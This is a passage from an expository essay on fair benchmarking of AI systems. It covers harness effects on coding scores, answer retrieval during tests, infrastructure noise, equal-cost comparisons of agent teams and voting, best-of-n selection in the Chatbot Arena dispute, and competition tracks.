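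In April, the benchmark paper ruled out all harnesses for official scores. It also predicted that companies would build the most general ideas from harness research into their APIs, as they had with step-by-step reasoning. Retained reasoning and compaction fit that prediction well, and the boundary between model and harness will probably keep moving.

### One model in eight harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is an unusual test, and the Standard harness is unusually bare. On coding tasks, the differences between harnesses are smaller but still larger than many leads on a leaderboard. The developers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open model, ran it in eight harness configurations with the same sampling settings and tasks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives the results at maximum reasoning effort for DeepSWE, a set of software-engineering problems, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks at a computer's command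 line:

| Harness | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE | 74.2% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal | 72.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard | 70.5% | 85.8% |
| Claude Code | 69.8% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC | 67.6% | 85.8% |
| Pi | 66.2% | 86.1% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| OpenCode | 65.5% | 85.0% |

The top two rows show the simplest harnesses, which give the model only a command line. DeepSeek's Standard mode offers 26 tools and does worse on both tests. More tools evidently don't help every model, though they may help others.

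DeepSeek's developers conclude that the model's abilities carry over well between harnesses. That is fair in that its scores never collapse, but they range over 8.7 points on DeepSWE. The report's main table uses the mini-SWE score, which puts the model ahead of Claude Opus 5 by 0.2 points and GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.2 on that benchmark. The developers had a good reason to use mini-SWE, since the benchmark's official setup requires it, but a customer who runs the model in Codex or OpenCode shouldn't expect the same ranking.

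Reasoning effort has a similar influence on scores. Raising it from 25 to 100 on DeepSeek's scale added 8.2 points both on DeepSWE with mini-SWE and on Terminal-Bench with the Minimal harness. Across three harnesses, more effort always led to longer runs, but accuracy sometimes levelled off or fell at intermediate settings. The gain from more effort also depends on the harness. On DeepSWE, the Minimal harness scored lowest of the three at low effort but gained the most from raising it, and it led Claude Code by 2.8 points at the highest setting.

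A change of harness can reverse the order of two models as well. Snorkel AI's results for Terminal-Bench 2.1 include two models tested both with Terminus 2, a harness from the benchmark's makers, and with a harness from the model's own company:

| Model | Terminus 2 | Own company's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.9% | 65.8% (Gemini CLI) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.1% | 68.9% (Claude Code) |
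| Gemini's lead | +7.8 | −3.1 |

Each score has a margin of error of 2.5 to 2.8 points, so Claude's lead in the last column could be chance, but Gemini's lead with Terminus 2 is less likely to be. Gemini 3 Pro scored eight points lower in Google's own harness than in the neutral one. A score from a provider's harness therefore reflects what its customers get, which isn't always the best the model can do.

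For this reason, Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench scores for each combination of model and harness. It also notes that some harnesses set or adjust the model's reasoning effort in ways that an evaluator can neither see nor correct. Two runs labelled with the same model may therefore differ in effort as well as in harness.

### An audit of the SWE-bench leaderboard

The most extensive evidence on coding harnesses comes from SWE-bench Verified, a public leaderboard that publishes whether each submission solved each of the 500 problems. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed 134 submissions and identified the model and harness behind each one where they could. Only 61 submissions gave a single usable model name.

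Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine harnesses. It solved 168 problems with the worst and 317 with the best, a range of 29.8 percentage points. The top thirty spanned only 8.8 points, despite their different models and harnesses. For the typical model with at least two harnesses, the range across harnesses was 15.6 points, compared with 12.0 points across models in the typical harness.

These ranges don't isolate the effect of the harness, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Teams chose their models and harnesses together, and some put in more work than others. Harnesses also changed over time under the same name. Three submissions that combined Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a harness called epam-ai-run solved 198, 277 and 314 problems. DeepSeek avoided these difficulties by running everything itself, and its smaller range of 8.7 points may be a better guide to how much the choice among good, current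 harnesses affects scores.

The audit also tested for interactions between harness and model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, epam-ai-run solved 95 more problems than another harness, SWE-agent, but with Claude Sonnet 4 it solved only 51 more. In two other comparisons, the order of epam-ai-run and its competitor reversed when the model changed from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o. Six of the nine interactions remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The models therefore cannot be ranked by subtracting a fixed number of points for each harness.

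Liu and colleagues then checked whether neighbouring entries in the top thirty really differ. They used McNemar's test, which ignores problems that both systems solved or both failed. Let b be the number of problems that only the first system solved and c the number that only the second solved. If the systems are equally good, each of these b + c problems is like a coin toss, and the difference is significant only if, roughly,

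|b − c| > 1.96 · √(b + c)

Neighbouring systems typically had different results on 61 problems, so one would have needed a lead of about 15 problems, or three percentage points, to pass the test. The typical lead was one problem, and none of the 29 neighbouring pairs passed.

This test compares the systems problem by problem, which makes it more sensitive than Huang's, which could not distinguish most pairs in the top ten. It can distinguish entries further apart. Among all 435 pairs in the top thirty, 194 differed significantly before correction for multiple tests and 41 afterwards. On the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 problems and a much wider spread of scores, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs differed.

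Adding more problems of the same kind to the smaller benchmark would do little to separate the top systems. The top ten all solved the same 285 problems and all failed the same 51, so only the other 164 distinguish them. Liu and colleagues estimate that separating a typical pair of top systems with adjacent ranks would take about 26,000 problems like the current ones.

The audit has only one run per submission, so it can't measure how much a system's score varies between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on the same benchmark with three models and two harnesses. The score of a single system varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. A difference of that size between two harnesses is weak evidence that one is better unless each has been run several times.

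### Tools that can find the answer

Tools can let a model look up a benchmark's answers, which it couldn't do by reasoning alone. SWE-bench problems, for example, come from real software projects whose developers have already published the fixes. A model with internet access, or with the project's full history on disk, may find the fix there. This has the same effect as contamination, but it happens during the test, so checking the training data won't reveal it.

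Cursor, a company that makes a coding assistant, audited runs on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. In 63% of the problems that Claude Opus 4.8 solved, it had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Cursor then hid the project history and restricted internet access:

| Model | Open access | Restricted access | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, max effort | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |

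The restrictions widened the deficit of Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, from 12.4 points to 19.0. Opus 4.8 lost far less than 63% of its successes, so it could apparently solve most of the problems whose answers it had looked up. Restricting internet access can also block documentation that a human programmer would use, which may explain some of the drop. Even so, a score with open access is a poor measure of programming skill when the answers are online.

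ARC Prize leaves tools off by default and never enables web search, partly because a search could expose its hidden games. DeepSeek removed project histories and restricted internet access in its coding tests.

### Memory, processors and time

Two evaluators can use the same model and harness and still get different scores because one has a more powerful computer. On a coding benchmark, the model may install packages, start programs and run large test suites, all of which need memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Anthropic's system immediately stopped any task that exceeded the recommended resources, while the leaderboard's system let tasks exceed them briefly.

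Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same harness with six levels of resources. Infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% of tasks with strict limits to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% with no limit. Up to three times the recommended resources, success rates changed no more than chance would explain, because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Between that level and no limit, success rates rose by almost 4 percentage points, while infrastructure failures fell by only 1.6 points.

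At most 1.6 of those 4 points can therefore come from avoided crashes. The rest came from approaches that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of standard packages, which works with generous limits but crashes with tight ones. Others write the mathematics from scratch, which works either way. The resource limit favours some models' approaches over others. The total difference between the strictest and most generous settings was 6 points.

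The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Time limits can also matter. Anthropic's engineers noticed that scores seemed to vary with the time of day, perhaps because the API was slower when busy, though they didn't measure this. They advise readers to doubt leads of less than 3 points on such benchmarks unless the evaluators have documented and matched the setup.

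Anthropic's remedy is to give each task a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the system stops it, with the two set so that scores at either level differ by no more than chance. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench similarly ran its tasks with plenty of spare resources to find limits that don't affect the results. The new version has fewer timeouts and errors than the last, and most remaining errors come from models that refuse a task or exceed their token limit.

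## Comparing at equal cost

Retries, tools, memory and longer reasoning can all raise a score, but they use extra resources. A cost-matched comparison allows every addition but gives each system the same budget. If a team of agents uses ten times as much computation as one answer from a single model, the single model may use that amount to make ten attempts and take a vote. Unlike switching the additions off for every system, this tests whether an addition is a better use of the budget than the alternatives.

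### The cost frontier

The cost frontier, often called the Pareto frontier, is the best score available at each budget:

F(B) = the highest score of any system with an average cost of at most B

Kapoor and colleagues made the case for plotting it in 2024, using the coding agents whose elaborate designs did no better than simple retries. They ran each system five times on HumanEval and reported the average accuracy and the average bill for the whole set of problems:

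| System | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one attempt | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| Escalation from cheap to expensive models | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| LDB with GPT-3.5 | 80.2% | $0.63 |
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Warming (retries) with GPT-4 | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Reflexion and LATS cost more than a single attempt by GPT-4 and score lower.

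One attempt by GPT-4 isn't on the frontier, even though no system in the table is both cheaper and more accurate. A user can divide problems at random between two systems to get any combination of cost and accuracy on the straight line between them. Sending 76% of the problems to warming and the rest to escalation would cost $1.93, the same as one attempt by GPT-4, and would solve more problems, about 91.2%.

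The best point on the frontier depends on how much a success is worth to the buyer. Huang subtracts λ times the cost per task from the success rate and picks the system with the highest result. Among the four comparable systems on tau2-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first until λ reached 0.0514 per dollar, when o4-mini overtook it. At that λ, a solved task is worth about $19.50 (1/0.0514). A business that values a solved request at less than that should prefer o4-mini, although the threshold is imprecise because the systems' scores were close. Because buyers value successes differently, Huang recommends reporting cost separately from the score.

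### Tokens, dollars, calls and time

The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. In a hypothetical example, a large model costs $20 per million tokens, a small one costs $1, and each writes 1,000 tokens per attempt.

| Budget per question | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 70% (one attempt) | 60% (one attempt) |
| 2 cents | 70% (one attempt) | 73% (vote of 20) |

The large model does better when both models use the same number of tokens, and the small model does better when both cost the same in dollars. The small model may also be just as fast if its 20 attempts run at the same time, but it takes much longer if they run one after another.

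Training computation is a suitable unit for claims about architectures and training methods. Kapoor and colleagues prefer it to dollars for research because it doesn't change over time or favour companies with economies of scale. But they consider technical substitutes for price misleading for buyers. For example, Mistral advertised a model with a chart that measured cost by active parameters, the ones used to process each token. On that chart, Mixtral 8x7B cost about the same as Llama 2 13B, but one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral.

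Tokens are easy to count, but a comparison at equal tokens depends on whether input tokens are included. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) reports a pilot in which a customer-service agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Matching total tokens would therefore mostly penalize a team of agents for reading the same prompts several times, while matching output tokens ignores that reading. Providers also discount input that they have stored from an earlier call. Ignoring the discount would have overstated the cost of one of Yang and Shi's agents by 42%.

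Counting model calls gives a one-line reply the same weight as a long proof. Elapsed time matters to anyone waiting for an answer, but it depends on server load and on how many calls run in parallel.

Some evaluators divide accuracy by tokens. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026) tested models on logic puzzles that require keeping track of changing facts. GPT-5 got 92% right using 6,897 tokens per puzzle, and o3 got 89% right using 5,869, so o3 gave more correct answers per 1,000 tokens. This ratio is useful for spotting waste but risky for choosing a model, because a model that guessed immediately, with 20% accuracy and 100 tokens per puzzle, would easily score higher on it than either of them.

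Costs also depend on how people use a system. The NovelQA benchmark presents all its questions about a novel at once, so a model that takes in the whole book reads it only once. Kapoor and colleagues found that on this benchmark, a system that looks up relevant passages instead was about as accurate and cost half as much. When questions arrived one at a time, as they would from real readers, the lookup system cost less than a twentieth as much as the model that read the whole book.

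### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, applied cost frontiers on a larger scale. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, using 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000 in total. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier for a given benchmark. The most expensive model was on the frontier for only one benchmark, while the cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it for seven. A model on the frontier isn't necessarily a good choice, though, because a very cheap model can get there with a low score.

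The harness can change the cost much more than the score. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, GPT-5 in one harness cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in another cost $1,577, but their accuracies differed by only two percentage points. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a similar finding for coding agents from the HarnessTax study. A higher score can also cost less, as GPT-6 Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3.

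The leaderboard also shows that the choice of unit affects the results. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks when the researchers counted tokens, but for only one when they counted dollars. Higher reasoning effort, which usually costs more, did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

### Teams of agents against a single model

Equal-cost comparisons have been hardest on multi-agent systems, in which several copies of a model debate, divide up the work or check each other. Developers have often compared such a team with one answer from one model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a rule for judging these comparisons that doesn't require exactly equal budgets:

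- To show that a team is better, the baseline must use at least as much of the chosen resource as the team.
- To show that a team is no better, the baseline must use no more than the team.

A debate among K agents over T rounds costs as many tokens as k separate answers, where

k = KT + (T − 1) · K(K − 1) · r

The first term counts the agents' own turns, and the second counts the tokens they spend reading each other's last messages. Here r is the share of an answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads in the prompt. With five agents, three rounds and r = 0.2, k is 15 + 40 × 0.2 = 23. A vote of five would give the baseline less than a quarter of the debate's budget.

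Even a vote of five is often enough, however. In results that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi takes from Choi and colleagues, a single answer averaged 67.0%, a five-agent debate 71.5%, and a vote on the debaters' opening answers 74.7%. The debate's apparent gain divides as follows:

71.5 − 67.0 = (74.7 − 67.0) + (71.5 − 74.7) = 7.7 − 3.2

Having five answers added 7.7 points, but discussing them then removed 3.2. The vote must have taken less compute than the full debate, because it used only the first round.

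Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies in this way. Teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons that also had a voting baseline, but in 53 of these they did not beat the vote. By one estimate, only 15 of those 53 wins over a single answer were statistically significant. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the proportion doesn't represent the whole literature.

In a new experiment on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated for three rounds. The debate scored 56.7% using 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote over 16 answers scored 58.1% using 13,982 tokens. The 95% interval for the difference includes an advantage for debate of up to 3.5 points.

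Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, matched reasoning tokens instead. They gave a single model and five kinds of team the same limit on questions that require combining several facts. These are averages over four models and two benchmarks, for the single model and three of the teams:

| Reasoning tokens allowed | Single model | Steps in sequence | Debate | Several answers and a judge |
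|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Whether debate wins depends on the token budget. It leads by eight points at 100 tokens, where the models can barely reason, but trails by three at 1,000 and by less than one at 10,000. A comparison at only one budget could have produced any of these three results.

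The limits also don't guarantee equal token use. With 1,000 tokens allowed, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about half as many alone as it did in the sequential team, by the researchers' approximate count, which makes the single model's result more impressive. But teams did better when the researchers damaged the text, and the sequential team clearly beat the single model after they replaced 70% of the text's tokens with random ones.

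Yang and Shi compared a single agent with a team of three on tau2-bench. In the team, one agent planned and talked to the customer, another used the database and a third advised on company policy. The team could write up to four times as many tokens as the single agent wrote in a fairly long conversation, but it scored 28 points lower on average across 12 combinations of model and subject. When the researchers removed the limit in three cases, the team at best matched the single agent's score, while writing 5.5 times the single agent's typical output.

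The 28-point result is specific to this team, which had a serious flaw. The planner never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and when the database agent was ordered to change records, it followed the order exactly only about a quarter of the time. The researchers built a fix but didn't rerun the full test. Their results also count against the rule of thumb in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) that teams help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time. In the two cases where the single agent was clearly below that level, the team lost by 13 and 22 points.

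Some teams do win. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit, the main exception is *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), where teams led by 2.0 points at comparable, though not exactly matched, computation. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared a vote of five with six systems that design teams automatically. The vote was usually more accurate, often at less than a tenth of the cost, but some teams did clearly better on very hard mathematics questions with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper's hand-designed team also did well on a financial task with separable parts, except with the weaker GPT-4o. To win, a team seems to need both a capable model and work that can be divided.

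### Tuning and failed runs

Published costs usually cover a single clean run of the finished system. Finding good prompts or a good team design costs money too. If this fixed cost is F and each use costs v, the total cost of n uses is F + n · v. A tuned system becomes cheaper than a simpler one after

n = (F_tuned − F_simple) / (v_simple − v_tuned)

uses. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues tuned a GPT-3.5 system that finds documents for answering questions. Tuning cost $2.71 and reduced the price per 100 questions from $0.38 to $0.17, with similar accuracy. The simpler version cost only $0.03 to set up, so the tuned one pays for itself after about 1,300 questions. On the 200 test questions alone, it was nearly four times as expensive in total, although a table of running costs would show it at less than half the price.

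Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *At Equal Inference Cost*, counted tuning separately. They gave a program the same number of model calls to improve the prompts of a single agent as to improve those of a three-agent team. After tuning, the team solved 76.9% of 134 simulated household tasks and the single agent 75.4%, a difference of two tasks. The team used 32.2 calls per task and the single agent 18.0. If each had been given the same number of test runs during tuning instead, the team would have received far more calls. Jwalapuram and colleagues likewise include the search for a team design in their costs.

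Cost comparisons can easily leave out failures. In one of Kapoor and colleagues' checks, LATS ran for more than five hours on one problem, so they marked the problem wrong and excluded its time and cost. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard discarded its results for one customer-service agent because the agent's prompt contained examples from the benchmark. It also never ran Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, because the expected cost was about $20,000. A cost frontier can therefore be missing systems that were too expensive to test.

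### Changing prices and hidden tokens

People often object to comparing costs in dollars because prices change. The price of o3 fell by 80% after its release, and a cut like that could put a system on the frontier without any change to the system. Publishing separate counts of full-price input, discounted input and output tokens solves this by letting readers apply current prices.

Hidden reasoning is harder to match between systems, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how many tokens its effort settings allow. Total output is easier to check. Yang and Shi's token counts matched their bills to within 1%, but about 7% of the Gemini calls in that check didn't report reasoning and visible text separately. Matching total output tokens is therefore safer than matching reasoning tokens alone.

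Training is a far larger fixed cost than tuning, and outsiders rarely know how many uses it will be spread over. The price of an answer includes whatever part of that cost the provider chooses to recover. Comparing systems at equal prices therefore makes sense for someone who buys answers, but not for someone deciding whether to train a model.

### What an equal-cost result can settle

Equal cost is the right standard for many claims about systems. An equal-cost comparison can show which of the tested systems is best for a buyer with a given budget, at current prices and on similar tasks. It's less suitable for claims about models, because a weak model can win if it's cheap enough to run many times.

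An equal-cost comparison can refute the claim that a method uses computation better than plain voting does. If the method wins, the comparison shows only that it beats the baselines tested, since there may be a better way to use the same budget. A win also doesn't show why the method works.

In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiments, five agents had to choose among four candidates, and each agent saw only part of the evidence. Debate scored 18.2% and a vote with nearly the same number of tokens scored 1.0%, both below the 25% expected from random guessing. When the researcher replaced the agents' messages with messages from other questions, debate's score rose to 24.8%, with about 50% more tokens. The original messages had apparently done little to combine the evidence, despite debate's lead over the vote. A single call given all the evidence scored 92.5% with 777 tokens.

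## How leaderboards exaggerate differences, and the rules meant to prevent it

A comparison is unfair if one team ran a hundred experiments and published the best result while the other ran only one, even if both systems had the same budget per answer. Most leaderboards show an entry's highest score but not the number of attempts behind it. They also list results from different years side by side, although the later teams had better techniques available.

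### Old baselines and accumulated tricks

As with ResNet-50-D, most of the lead that ResNeXt-50 and RegNetY-4GF had over ResNet-50 came from the old baseline's weaker recipe. When Wightman and colleagues trained these networks with their A1 recipe, ResNeXt-50's lead fell from 1.5 points to 0.1, and RegNetY-4GF's fell from 3.3 to 1.1.

Weak baselines can mislead a whole field for years. Dehghani and colleagues cite a 2009 study that blamed weak baselines for a decade of stagnation in information retrieval, the study of search. In 2021 they thought machine learning had largely overcome this problem, but the later retests of medical-imaging networks and optimizers suggest they were too optimistic.

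Entrants to a popular benchmark also add more techniques every year, which widens the score gap between new systems and old baselines that lack them. On GLUE, for example, it became common to train a model on MNLI before training it on certain other tasks, as RoBERTa's developers did. Entrants copied other very specific settings too, and these became known as the "standard GLUE tricks".

Dehghani and colleagues point out that the same tricks can also hold back a new idea, because a method that can't use any of them starts with a serious disadvantage. They also count eight GLUE tasks, seven of which require a model to judge how two or more passages relate. This format can favour models that read the passages together, an approach that is often impractical for large collections of text.

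Gains from such tuning may not carry over to other tests. On ImageNet, the A1 recipe improved ResNet-50 by 4.3 points over the version in the PyTorch library. After Wightman and colleagues fine-tuned both versions on five smaller image datasets, the A1 version led by at most 0.7 points. Both versions scored about 98% on two of those datasets, which left almost no room for improvement. But the scores were also close on iNaturalist 2019, a collection of wildlife photographs, at 73.2% and 73.9%, where there was plenty of room.

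Developers can also choose which tasks to report. Dehghani and colleagues ranked about 55 models on every possible set of four of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor. Across the 70 sets, six different models ranked first.

### The best of many runs

Suppose a team runs the same experiment n times and reports the highest score. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the team can expect to report

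E[best of n] = μ + eₙ · σ

where eₙ depends only on the number of runs. The table applies this to Wightman and colleagues' experiment with 100 seeds, using its mean of 79.72% and standard deviation of 0.10.

| Runs | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected best ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 79.78% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 79.84% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 79.87% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 79.91% |
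| 50 | 2.25 | 79.94% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 79.97% |

The best of the 100 runs scored 79.98%, almost exactly as predicted. Picking the best of ten runs gives about 60% of the benefit of picking the best of a hundred. The benefit is mostly luck with a particular set of images, since the seed that did best on ImageNet-V2 was only average on the original images.

Selection can also happen by accident. Wightman and colleagues used seed 0 for their other experiments, so they chose their settings by comparing runs with that seed. With the final settings, seed 0 scored 79.85%, which they acknowledge is 0.13 points above the average of the 100 seeds. In one set of ablations, changing one or two settings lowered the score to between 79.57% and 79.62%. Those scores are 0.23 to 0.28 points below the seed-0 result but only 0.10 to 0.15 below the average, so about half of each apparent effect may be luck.

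Wightman and colleagues' most flattering result was 80.54%, from one run with the A1 recipe and a particular way of cropping the test images. They regard that run as overfitted and recommend against reporting the number.

A leaderboard makes a similar selection across teams. If ten systems are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the expected gap between first and last place is about three standard deviations. First place will lead second by about half a standard deviation on average.

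### Private variants in Chatbot Arena

In 2025, this kind of selection caused a public dispute over Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on votes. Visitors to its website enter a request, see answers from two unnamed models, and choose the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score)/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the votes.

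*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined data on 243 models and about two million votes from Chatbot Arena. It found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there shortly before releasing Llama 4, and that Google had tested 10 in early 2025. A provider could see every variant's score and publish only the best. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

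To measure the effect, researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

Arena, which runs the site, correctly replied that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error, which were about 20 points either way. But the copies still had different ranks, so a provider that keeps only the better one gets the higher rank. The 38-point gap between the two versions of the larger model is probably not all chance, although Singh and colleagues describe those scores as the highest and lowest they obtained.

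The two sides disagreed more about how much a provider gains from testing many variants. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their paper reports it as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena objects in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the result depends entirely on how widely the simulated scores vary. By the formula above, the first gain requires a standard deviation of 65 points and the second only 27.

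Arena's own simulation tested 50 identical copies of a model, with 3,000 votes each, and found that picking the best score produced a gain of about 11 points. A rough calculation gives a similar result. After 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, chance alone gives a score a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the best of 50 copies would score about 14 points too high.

Much of the disagreement disappears once real differences between variants are separated from luck. Suppose the true quality of the variants has a standard deviation of τ and the error in their scores has a standard deviation of σ. The best of n variants will then score above the average variant by about

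eₙ · √(τ² + σ²)

The variants' true quality accounts for a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of this gain, and luck accounts for the rest. With 27 variants, a σ of 6 and an illustrative τ of 20, the gain is about 42 points, of which 38 come from true quality.

Arena considers the real part harmless because a benchmark should help providers find their best model. It also argues that the lucky part fades as new votes come in. Both points are reasonable, but neither makes the comparison fair to a rival that tested only one variant. The gap between their scores may reflect the amount of tuning more than the quality of either company's methods. Arena also stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a provider releases. Willison, a programmer and blogger, was disappointed by this response and thought it skipped over the paper's point that a provider can test 27 variants and release whichever scored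 highest.

A model variant that wins more votes may not be better at anything else. Meta's Llama 4 entry on Arena was customised to appeal to human voters and was not the version people could download. Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer and that Arena was adding the public version to its site (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Testing on the site also gives providers visitors' requests, which they can use as training data. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a mixture with 70% Arena data, which raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The Arena data helped little on other tasks, as one would expect from task data. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not apply to the site.

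Arena also disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models' share, which it put at 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because of how "open" is defined. Singh and colleagues estimate that fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data and other models with downloadable weights received 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%.

### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues described testing many variants as an unstated policy, and Arena replied that its rules had been public since March 2024. LMSYS (2024), the group that started the site, had published a policy that let providers test unreleased models anonymously, see the results privately and withdraw a model early, but it didn't mention testing several variants at once.

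The April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* explicitly lets every provider test multiple variants. If a model was tested before its release, its score counts as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, which is close to one of the paper's recommendations.

Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish the scores of all variants and set a public limit on variants, such as three at a time. Arena adopted neither proposal. Its rules now correct for lucky scores, but a provider can still choose the best of many variants without telling anyone how many it tried. A later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules.

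### Limits on the number of submissions

ImageNet's organisers had tried to prevent such selection by letting each team submit only twice a week to a server that scored entries against hidden labels. ImageNet (2015) announced in June that a team from Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in under six months, when the limit allowed fewer than 50. The organisers asked the company not to enter for the next 12 months, and the team apologised.

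According to the announcement, the extra submissions let the team pick the best of many very similar systems and use the test results to decide what to develop next. Picking the luckiest system probably helped little. For a system with an error rate of 6.7%, about that of the best classifier in 2014, the random choice of 100,000 test images gives the measured error a standard deviation of about 0.08 percentage points. The best of 200 equally good systems would gain about 0.22 points by luck, compared with 0.18 for the best of 48. Similar systems would gain even less because they make many of the same mistakes.

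Using test results to guide development can do more damage, at least in theory. Dehghani and colleagues cite a result that someone who knows the scores of i earlier models on N test examples can inflate the next score by an amount on the order of √(i/N). For 200 submissions and 100,000 images, that is about 4.5 points, ignoring a constant factor. But inflation that large requires a deliberate attack. Studies of Kaggle competitions and newly collected test sets found much less overfitting, and having many categories, as ImageNet does, makes overfitting harder.

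### What tracks hold fixed

Limits on submissions control selection but not differences in data, models or recipes. For those, organisers use separate tracks, or marks that disclose an addition. The table compares six examples:

| Contest and category | Held fixed | Only declared | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet 2014, provided data | Training images and labels | That the entry used no other data | Organisers score answers against hidden labels |
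| WMT 2026, constrained | A maximum size for the final model | Training data and any larger models used in development | Anyone can inspect the released weights |
| NIST speaker recognition, fixed training | Permitted training recordings | That the team used no others | NIST scores answers against a hidden key |
| MLPerf Training, closed | Model, data and target accuracy | Little, because entrants submit their code | Other entrants review the code |
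| Matbench Discovery, compliant | Permitted training data | What the model was trained on | Maintainers review submissions |
| Papers with Code, extra-data mark | Nothing | Whether the system used extra data | Users of the site could correct entries |

A hidden answer key prevents entrants from scoring their own results, but it doesn't show what they trained on. ImageNet (2014) even allowed "closed" entries, whose developers had to publish only an abstract, to attract companies that couldn't reveal their algorithms.

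Whether data counted as extra also depended on the task. A network pretrained on ImageNet's classification images belonged in the provided-data track for classification but in the external-data track for detection, where systems locate objects in a picture.

ImageNet's detection results show what such tracks reveal. The score is mean average precision, which rewards a system for finding many objects with few false alarms, given here out of 100:

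| Entry | Provided data | External data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best in each track | 37.2 | 43.9 | 6.7 |
| UvA-Euvision, which entered both | 32.0 | 35.4 | 3.4 |

The gap between the two tracks' winners is a poor estimate of the value of external data, because different teams built the two systems. UvA-Euvision's results with and without external data give a better estimate, about half as large, although the team may have changed other things too. The tracks also didn't limit inference-time enhancements. GoogLeNet, the winner with external data, was an ensemble that scored 5.9 points higher than its developers' single model, which scored 38.0. That difference was larger than the 3.4 points UvA-Euvision gained with external data.

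### Translation contests and the limit on size

WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, has changed the rules of its strict, or "constrained", track as practice has changed. Under the WMT (2025) rules, constrained systems competed only with each other, while unconstrained systems competed with all entries. The organisers had dropped their earlier restrictions on training data. Instead, a constrained system had to use public data and models, have fewer than 20 billion parameters and release its weights.

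Most entrants that year built on large language models, whose pretraining data they couldn't control, so a track limited to a short list of texts would have excluded most of them. But limiting model size doesn't isolate the effect of the translation method. The winner may have had better data, or it may have learned from a much larger model, which the rules expressly permit.

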